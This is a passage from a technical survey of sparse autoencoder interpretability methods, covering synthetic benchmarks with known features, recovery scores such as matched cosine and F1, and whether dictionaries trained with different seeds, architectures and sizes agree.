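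The match in sparsity was imperfect. The random encoder averaged 123 active latents per token and the SAE 128, but the random encoder's median was 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. Some of the gap may come from this uneven use of the dictionary. Giving each random latent its own threshold, so that it fires as often as a learned one, would make the control closer.

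A rule can fix the size of the required advantage as well. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of SAEs on image models, requires a success rate to exceed the baseline rate q by more than

min(0.1, (1 − q)/2)

The lead must exceed 10 points over a baseline of 30%, but only 5 over a baseline of 90%, where the largest possible lead is 10. One baseline uses SAEs with frozen random decoders. Another keeps the trained SAEs but swaps the matches between their latents, so it tests the matching and not the quality of the dictionary.

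For interventions, the rule also has to fix the strength. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) set a steering strength of 4 in advance. At that strength, random directions of the same length recovered 13.4% of the intended effect, and latents from all 15 dictionaries did better. At strengths of 6 and above, the random directions reached 48%, because a large enough push in any direction moved the output. A researcher who chose the best strength after seeing the results could have attributed much of that general disturbance to a latent.

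## Testing the method on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data lets a researcher directly measure how many features a dictionary has recovered, because the true features are known. None of the controls in the previous section can do this for a real model, because nobody has a list of its features. For a synthetic test, the researcher chooses the feature directions and how often each feature is active, adds up the directions of the active features to make artificial activations, and trains an SAE on these sums alone. The researcher then compares the SAE's latents with the chosen features.

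### Three ways to score recovery

The simplest score takes each true feature and looks for the latent closest to it:

best cosine of feature i = the largest cosine between wᵢ and any latent's decoder direction

A feature counts as recovered if its highest cosine similarity with any latent exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.8. This score can count the same latent as recovering several features. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) therefore compares methods only on data with the same correlation between features. In its most correlated setting, each feature is about 0.55 times its own random direction plus 0.84 times a direction common to all of them. A single latent along the common direction would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.84 with every feature, so all of them would count as recovered.

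One-to-one matched cosine prevents this sharing by pairing each latent with a different feature. It uses the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine and averages over the pairs.

Both scores depend only on directions. The third, F1 of firing, measures how well each latent detects the feature that its direction matches best.

The earlier animal and bird example shows how the scores differ. The absorbed dictionary has one latent along "animal" and one halfway between "animal" and "bird".

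| Score | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Best cosine for "animal" | 1 | 1 |
| Best cosine for "bird" | 1 | 0.71 |
| One-to-one matched cosine | 1 | 0.85 |
| F1 of the first latent | 1 | 0.89 |
| F1 of the second latent | 1 | 1 or 0.33 |

The last entry has two values because the second latent is equally close to both features. It detects birds perfectly but misses four fifths of the animals, so its score depends on which feature a slight change in its direction would bring it closer to.

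A dictionary can also have perfect directions while its latents activate incorrectly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature lies along one dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An encoder that reads along the true directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The third latent is zero although its feature is present, and the second is smaller than the first although its feature is the strongest. Both cosine scores would be 1, and F1 would reflect the missed firing but not the shrunken value.

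Each score also needs to be compared with its chance level. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, a feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent is typically about 0.35, so an average of 0.5 would be only about 0.15 above chance.

### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature switched on independently of the others, with a strength close to 1, and about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the typical number active.

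In the first version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features at a cutoff of 0.8. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance.

In the second version, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail in real dictionaries. All four SAEs explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

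Uneven firing rates explain part of the mismatch between recovery and reconstruction. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct much of its input while missing most of the known features. But TopK found several times as many features as the other SAEs without explaining noticeably more variance, so a researcher couldn't have used explained variance to decide which dictionary to trust.

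Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but this is a conjecture. BatchTopK lets that number vary between inputs, so it should better suit their data, where the number of active features also varies, mostly between 11 and 29.

Their synthetic data are unusually crowded, so they aren't justified in their further claim that real activations, whose features are correlated, would only be harder. They matched the ratio of latents to dimensions in their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, but not the number of active features per dimension. The synthetic data have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while an L0 of 160 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is one for every 14. Crowding increases the interference between active features, which in the synthetic data is typically nearly half the size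 of a feature. An encoder that used the true feature directions would give about 50 inactive features a higher score than a typical active one. A trained encoder can do better, but the failure of three SAEs here may be due more to crowding than to any weakness SAEs would have on language models.

They also found that frozen versions of TopK nearly matched the trained version on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. The comparison can't establish this. Its scores barely differ between learned and random directions, so we can't use them to tell whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than BatchTopK does.

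### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard dataset with more of the complications that researchers expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's largest overlap with another is about 0.15 on average. The generator produces an activation in four steps:

1. Draw a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switch on the features whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give a few features high firing rates and most of them low ones.
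2. Apply the trees. There are 128, each with four children per node and three levels below the root, and together they contain 10,880 features. A child switches off if its parent is off, and at most one of a parent's children stays on.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, and scale a child's strength with its parent's.
4. Add up the active features' directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector.

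About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have too few latents to represent every feature.

The experiment covered five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosine and the best F1, which peaked near 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) reconstructed well but had poor matched cosine and F1. Supervised linear probes, trained on the same activations with the true labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs therefore failed to extract all the information that a linear readout could recover from the activations.

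The size of that gap is harder to interpret. Each probe had its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as firing at any positive activation, so some of the difference may come from faint activations. However, the SAE's F1 is an average over latents, so features without a latent don't lower it, which could understate the gap.

The experiment on overlap shows most clearly why known features are useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which raised the typical largest overlap from about 0.11 to 0.26. As overlap grew, most SAEs explained less variance. MP-SAEs explained more, but their matched cosine and F1 fell, because many wrong latents fit the residual well at each step of matching pursuit when directions overlap heavily. On a real model, a researcher would have seen the better reconstruction but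 not the drop in matched cosine and F1, which can't be computed without known features.

### Whether benchmark scores track recovery

Most published comparisons of SAEs use scores that don't require known features, such as those in SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three of these scores against the known features in synthetic data. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark, made artificial versions of the SAEBench tasks, and computed the rank correlation between each score and matched cosine.

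Two of the scores, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, appeared in the previous section. The third, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on data where two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. The test then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

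| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery reasonably well. Targeted probe perturbation is unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 latents, and it does better on features too rare for the SAE to fit, which should have served as a negative control. Spurious correlation removal reverses sign as the number of latents grows. Even at 10 latents, a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activation levels, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this metric. The perturbation and correlation removal scores also both fell during training on Gemma-2-2B when Chanin switched off 500 latents.

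A second check used a public SAE for Gemma. Chanin shuffled its decoder directions among its latents, which destroys the link between when a latent fires and which direction it writes. Sparse probing barely changed (0.857 against 0.858) and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither score uses the decoder. Both correlate with recovery among ordinary SAEs because SAEs with good encoders tend to have good decoders, but that correlation could fail for a method that changes only the encoder or only the decoder. RAVEL, the editing test described earlier, fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so it does depend on the decoder directions.

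In this audit, Chanin couldn't compare automated interpretability or RAVEL with known features because both need real language. All the synthetic results also come from one family of generators. The correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the features fire, so conclusions from a single generator may not hold for others.

### Nested pairs without a tree prior

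Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied the amount of hierarchy in the data. The generator had 256 random features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 potential parent-child pairs. In a nested pair, the child could fire only when the parent did, and the share of nested pairs ranged from none to all. The SAEs were ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and no tree prior.

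Plascencia trained SAEs in 200 runs under the planned procedure and 3,300 with a faster optimizer. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no SAE recovered all 256 features at a cosine of 0.95, and no latent was a clean mixture of two features. Plascencia had expected either full recovery or the result that theory predicts for a single nested pair, in which the best dictionary absorbs the parent into the child's latent. In the 200 planned runs, the median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting that had come closest to recovery.

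Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase and concludes that near-perfect reconstruction is no evidence of recovery. The conclusion is right, but these SAEs were hardly sparse. The data had at most about 8 features active at a time, while the codes had at least 75 active latents on average, counting even very faint ones. That exceeds the 64 dimensions of the activations, and 65 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any activation in that space with nonnegative coefficients. Checking L0 would have revealed the problem. The result applies mainly to SAEs with too weak a sparsity penalty, and the SAEs people use on language models have far fewer active latents than dimensions.

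Nesting barely changed the share of features with a latent of their own at a cosine of 0.95, which in the best settings was 4.6% with no nested pairs and 4.5% with all pairs nested. However, nesting also made child features rarer, from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024, so the experiment can't separate the effects of hierarchy and rarity. It also doesn't show whether an SAE with a tree prior would have done better.

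### How the choice of generator can favour a method

Synthetic data with tree-structured features favors methods that assume a tree structure. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced Matryoshka SAEs and tested them on a toy dataset whose features form a tree. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues used a parent with three children and gave the Matryoshka SAE a single inner latent to match the parent. They also started training from the correct solution. These choices were reasonable because they wanted to see how the loss would pull the latents away from that solution, but such a test can't measure how well the method performs when its sizes don't match the data.

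How well MP-SAEs recover known features depends heavily on how the synthetic data is generated. On the hierarchical data in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they recovered the true dictionary perfectly and without absorption, but their recovery was poor on the larger benchmark. When features at the same level were strongly correlated in the original experiments, an MP-SAE tended to select only one child per parent instead of all the active ones. This behavior suits data with mutually exclusive siblings but would be an error in other data.

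The larger benchmark also fits the Matryoshka prior closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used nested subsets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. The smallest subset therefore has exactly one latent for each root. The later sizes match only loosely, because each subset includes the smaller ones while each level counts only its own features. The generator also assigns features to the trees level by level in order of frequency, so the roots are the 128 most frequent features. A Matryoshka SAE would tend to put these first even without a hierarchy.

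About a third of the features belong to no tree, but they don't provide a flat comparison because they are the rarest. The SAEs have room for 4,096 features, and the 4,096 most frequent all belong to trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy only by making it deeper. The deeper version also has 128 trees, but with two children per node and six levels below the root. These trees can hold 16,256 of the 16,384 features, compared with 10,880 in the standard version. Matryoshka SAEs again scored highest on matched cosine and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's other variations changed correlations, firing rates and strengths but kept the trees. The Matryoshka lead is therefore fairly stable across hierarchical datasets, but there is no result for data without a hierarchy. The lead could come from a better fit to hierarchies, from the convenient size of the first subset, or from an advantage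 on frequent features that would remain without trees.

On the flat data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had no lead over BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and all three recovered 7–9% of the features. This would be expected if the Matryoshka advantage depends on hierarchy, but those data also differ in crowding, dictionary size and much else. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on the hierarchical benchmark, Matryoshka came last. At a target L0 of 20, its average best cosine was 0.31, against 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hadn't tested. The two groups used different recovery scores and different training settings, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's adaptation of the Matryoshka training to revive latents that stop firing. The ranking of methods on this benchmark therefore depends on such details as well as on the priors.

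### The two-by-two design

A researcher can separate the effect of a prior from the effect of the structure by training SAEs with and without the prior on data with and without the structure. Of the experiments above, the larger benchmark covers both kinds of SAE on data with trees, Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment covers both on flat data, and Plascencia covers SAEs without the prior on both kinds of data. None of them covers all four combinations with one generator.

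The flat data have to match the hierarchical data in everything except the hierarchy. One way to do this is to shuffle each feature's values independently across inputs before generating the activations. This keeps every feature's direction, firing rate and strength, so the effect of hierarchy isn't confounded with rarity, as it was in Plascencia's experiment. Shuffling also removes any other correlations between features. If the generator includes such correlations, it is better to switch off only the parent-child rule and readjust the firing rates to match.

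The researcher then applies the same rule for claiming a parent-child pair to all four dictionaries. In flat data every claim is false, so

false-positive rate = pairs claimed in flat data ÷ pairs tested in flat data

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each dictionary yields 1,000 candidate pairs. In the data with a tree, 200 of them are real.

| | Data with a tree | Flat data |
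|---|---|---|
| SAE with a tree prior | 380 claimed (180 real, 200 false) | 250 claimed (all false) |
| SAE without a tree prior | 116 claimed (100 real, 16 false) | 20 claimed (all false) |

The SAE with the tree prior finds 90% of the real pairs, while the SAE without it finds 50%. On the flat data, however, the false-positive rate is 25% with the prior and 2% without it. Even where a tree exists, more than half of the pairs found with the prior are false. The SAE with the prior may still be better for producing a list of candidates to check, but its results are a poor basis for concluding that a hierarchy exists.

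For some combinations of method and rule, the false-positive rate is known in advance. For example, a rule based on activation coverage has a false-positive rate of 100% with a gated SAE. Without a gate, the rate has to be measured. Cao and colleagues had only examples of false pairs, but the rate could be measured on a flat dataset.

Estimating the rate requires enough independent runs. Pairs from one dictionary share the same training run, so 1,000 pairs aren't 1,000 independent tests. Plascencia calculates that observing no events in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and observing none in 200 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%.

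The test should also report recovery scores for the same four combinations of SAE (Matryoshka or ordinary) and data (tree-structured or flat). If Matryoshka SAEs outperformed ordinary ones by as much on flat data as on trees, their advantage would have little to do with hierarchy. They might also do worse than ordinary SAEs on flat data, which would show how much the hierarchical prior reduces recovery when it is wrong.

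### From synthetic data to a real model

Success on synthetic data shows that a method can recover a structure when the data have the form built into the generator, but not that a language model's activations have that form. In the larger benchmark, every feature is a single direction, and a child feature's direction is unrelated to its parent's. The days of the week, which lie on a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, don't fit the first assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, the correlations or the amount of hierarchy to match a real model, and that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

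They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in any respect that matters. Korznikov and colleagues' crowded data are probably harder in one respect, so a method's failure on them is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

An accurate prediction on synthetic data may test less than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues report that their formula for when a family should share one direction matched their synthetic data within 15% in all 30 settings. But that check calculated whether shared or separate codes scored better on generated samples and recorded where the answer changed, so it mostly confirmed the algebra. The more informative test used trained TopK SAEs, which switched between the two codes close to the predicted point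 in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children. Neither test could establish that families in a real model behave the same way, so the researchers also needed the holdout and shuffled families described earlier.

A false-positive rate from synthetic data has the same limitation. Suppose that 30% of candidate pairs in a real model pass the rule from the illustration, using the SAE with the tree prior. If its error rates carried over, the share of real pairs would be

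(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.08

So about 8% of the pairs would be real, although 30% passed. If the false-positive rate on the real model were 30% instead of 25%, the same pass rate would imply no hierarchy.

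## Comparing seeds, architectures and dictionary sizes

When the features of a real model are unknown, a researcher can train several dictionaries on the same activations and check whether they agree. If two runs differ only in their random starting weights but learn different latents, the activations didn't fully determine the latents, and the method partly did. Agreement is harder to interpret because it can also come from a prior that both runs share.

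### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order. Latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another, so a comparison has to start by pairing them up. Researchers use the same two rules as for matching latents to known features. They either pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. The two rules gave nearly identical results in the studies below, so the choice between them matters less than the cosine similarity threshold for counting a pair as shared.

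Most studies use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to match latents. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so unrelated latents almost never pass by chance if they are spread evenly through the space. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so about half of each latent's squared length is orthogonal to the other. A dominant direction in the activations can also produce a match. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.84 with that direction have a cosine of about 0.7 with each other, even if their remaining components are unrelated.

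Paulo and Belrose (2025) apply a stricter test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

### How much changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of their latents. With about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, they shared 42%. The share of latents with a counterpart in at least one other run grew slowly as runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

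A fairly harmless explanation is that the model has more features than the dictionary has latents, so each run learns a different selection of real features. Some unmatched latents do have good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But if the runs were sampling from one fixed list, larger dictionaries should cover more of it, and the overlap between runs should rise. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because larger dictionaries may also reach rarer features that are harder to learn reliably. But it makes it risky to treat an unmatched latent as one more entry in a list that further runs would complete.

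Sharing rates from different studies are comparable only if the SAEs were trained in similar ways. Two groups trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used 2,048 latents and found a match for 47% of them. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used 16,384 latents and found a match for fewer than 10% at the same cosine cutoff. The number of active latents and the training data also differed, so dictionary size may not explain the whole gap.

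A single average also hides large differences between latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated a reappearance probability for each latent:

p = number of other runs containing a latent with cosine ≥ 0.7 ÷ 95

They call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. For most latents, p was close to 0 or 1. The table gives the shares for several types of SAE with 16,384 latents.

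| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. In the table, however, the ReLU SAE explains noticeably less variance at about the same L0.

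Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cutoffs. Automated interpretability scores stayed high, much as they did for the random Pythia models described earlier. Stability across seeds therefore reflects something about the trained model that the interpretability scores don't capture.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

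An unstable latent could be noise, or one of many ways to divide a region of activation space that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much these latents contribute by switching off random groups of them. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four times as many. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than switching off stable latents did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

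They then compared the subspaces that the unstable latents span. The main directions from one run accounted for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that run's own main directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run worked nearly as well in another, with an F1 of about 0.7. Because roughly one latent in ten was unstable, labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 of about 0.2.

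A synthetic dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, shows how this can happen. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself better than chance. Two random directions in a plane have a 25% chance of a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so that rate is no evidence that the runs agree on individual directions.

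The subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones over about 620. Large subspaces overlap by chance, so the raw overlap can mislead. One common score takes directions in the smaller subspace and averages the share of their squared length that lies in the larger one. For random subspaces with p and q dimensions in a space of d dimensions, its expected value is

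max(p, q) / d

Delisle and Tan computed this score for groups of latents that point partly along a dominant direction. In GPT-2, these groups scored 0.68 across seeds, against 0.59 expected by chance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they scored only 0.36, but this was much further above the 0.04 expected by chance.

The classifier result is better evidence than the overlap alone because it separates unstable latents from the rest of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Where the subspace recurs above chance, a researcher can report that the activations contain a reproducible region associated with, for example, word fragments, but the evidence doesn't justify calling the individual latents inside it the model's units.

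### Changing the dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents, so they swap it for the overlapping latents there instead of adding it. Testing every latent this way would take too long, so for GPT-2 they use a shortcut and classify a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

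Doubling a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 latents to 1,536 produced 657 latents (43% of the larger dictionary) with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Different seeds alone probably don't explain so many unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

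A novel latent isn't necessarily a feature. Extra latents also reduced the error on the two round clouds described earlier, even though those clouds had no finer parts. Stitching shows that the smaller dictionary leaves out some of the variation in the activations, but further tests are needed to show that the model treats "make sure" as a unit.

Leask and colleagues also asked whether the latents in a large dictionary are combinations of simpler parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

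The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with that SAE's latents made the decomposition only slightly worse. This supports the view that large dictionaries contain many composed latents, as expected from the sparsity penalty. In another test, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random latents and each meta-latent's description was based on the latents that used it, including the one being tested.

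Like the SAE it decomposes, the meta-SAE is trained to find sparse combinations, so it would return a list of parts for any set of directions. Its success has to be measured against a control, such as random directions with the same covariance. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be error, but some could be a component specific to Einstein that is missing from the parts. As with the "red triangle" latent, such a component would be a reason to test whether the model represents the combination separately.

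Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. This is sensible for detecting or steering a concept, but a claim to have found the model's own categories is weaker if those categories change with dictionary size.

### Agreement that comes from the prior

Every run can return the same wrong dictionary. In the earlier animal and bird example, the L1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary. If every run of a ReLU SAE returned it, the runs would share 100% of their latents, but none would recover the fact that every bird is an animal.

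Delisle and Tan show how a penalty can create agreement in language models. A few very large values, called massive activations, often put most of the variance in a middle layer along one direction. In GPT-2, it holds about 97%. Suppose the activation is av, where v is that direction and a is positive. Let u be any unit vector at right angles to v. Two latents can then point in the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

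d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have activation a / (2 cos θ), their u components cancel and the latents reconstruct av exactly. This works for every choice of u and every angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, each latent has activation a. A second run could use the same angle but a different u, at right angles to the first, and its latents would have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of the first run. Both pairs give a TopK SAE the same loss, provided that k is at least 2.

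Removing one latent of a pair destroys the cancellation. When the two are 60 degrees apart, removing one causes as much error as removing both. These latents therefore rank extremely high when researchers measure importance by how much the model's predictions worsen without each latent. Among the 50 highest-ranked latents in GPT-2, only about 6% had a match in another run, compared with about 46% of the whole dictionary.

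An L1 penalty is lower for smaller θ, because the two activations sum to a / cos θ, which is 2a at 60 degrees and falls to a when both latents point along v. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty and retrained.

| SAE | Top 50 shared, no penalty | Top 50 shared, with penalty | Whole dictionary shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, TopK | 6% | 95% | 46% → 57% |
| GPT-2, gated | 11% | 98% | 41% → 55% |

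(A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.) For TopK, L0 and reconstruction outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the increase in agreement came from the method. Reported alone, the 95% figure could be mistaken for evidence that the network has a fixed set of important units, and the 6% figure for evidence that its important latents are arbitrary.

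Agreement can rise while the dictionary gets worse. With a very strong penalty on Pythia-1.4B, sharing across the whole dictionary rose from 63% to 93%, but L0 fell from 64 to about 8, and the variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%.

Delisle and Tan also raised agreement without adding a penalty. They removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and restored it afterwards, and sharing among the top 50 latents in GPT-2 rose from about 5% to 73%. With the original dictionaries, leaving the first token of each text out of the importance ranking raised sharing to 70%. So GPT-2 SAEs have many important latents that reproduce, but the latents that rebuild the dominant direction had pushed them out of the top 50. Agreement between latents from the penalised SAEs and those from SAEs trained without the dominant direction would be stronger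 evidence than the 95% or the 73%, because the two methods settle the ambiguity differently.

Jedryszek and Crook raised agreement with a penalty on the SAE's weights. Among live latents in Pythia-70M, the share that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, the live dictionary shrank from 16,384 latents to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they didn't test this. The surviving latents were better for steering the model, so the pruning may still be useful.

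Another way to make runs agree is to fix the order of the latents. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) extends the Matryoshka SAE so that the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on must each reconstruct the activation as well as possible. On Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between the positions of matched latents in two runs was nearly 0.8. The early latents were more similar across runs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the later latents and the dictionary as a whole were less similar.

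Some of the agreement on order comes from the loss, which rewards having one, though which latents come first still depends on the activations. In a toy dataset whose features had a clear order of frequency, the ordered SAE matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. An order can help when it suits the data, but Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong one can suppress equally valid dictionaries.

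Their most useful warning is that dictionaries can agree because they started from the same weights. They trained one ordered SAE on activations from each of two text collections, using the same starting weights for both. The two dictionaries agreed almost perfectly on order and had an average matched cosine of 0.8, probably because the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so published matches between its SAEs for different layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

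Some methods are now designed for consistency. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares one such method, based on sparse coding, with several types of SAE. A method that achieves consistency is easier to work with, but its consistency alone is not evidence that the concepts belong to the model.

### Choosing what to compare

Another run of the same method tests whether a result depends on the random start. Testing whether it depends on the prior takes a method that lacks the prior in question. The invented numbers from the previous section show how much this can matter. There, an SAE with a tree prior claimed 90% of real parent-child pairs and 25% of false ones, and an SAE without it claimed 50% and 2%. A claim by the first SAE is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 times as likely for a real pair as for a false one. If a second seed repeats the same claims because the prior drives them, the ratio stays at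 3.6. If the SAE without the prior also claims the pair, and its errors are independent of the first SAE's, the ratio becomes

(0.90 × 0.50) ÷ (0.25 × 0.02) = 90

The errors of different methods are rarely fully independent. ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all assume sparse, non-negative codes and a linear decoder, and all process one token at a time. Testing a claim about a property therefore requires comparing methods that differ on that property.

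| Claim | Comparison that adds little | More informative comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories never occur together | ReLU SAE and TopK SAE | TopK SAE and supervised probes |
| One concept sits above another | Two seeds of a Tree SAE | Tree SAE and plain TopK SAE |
| A concept divides into separate parts | Two seeds at one dictionary size | Different encoders at several sizes, checking that the boundaries coincide |
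| Two concept directions are at right angles | Two seeds of OrtSAE | OrtSAE and supervised probes |

The comparison itself then takes five steps:

1. State the claim and its level, which may be a single latent, a subspace or a graph of links between latents.
2. Train several seeds of each method with different starting weights. Shuffle the training data differently as well, since Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues held its order fixed and so measured only the effect of the starting weights.
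3. Match the runs on L0, number of live latents and reconstruction. Measure reconstruction outside any dominant direction too. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.
4. Compute agreement for the latents or links named in the claim, as well as for the whole dictionary.
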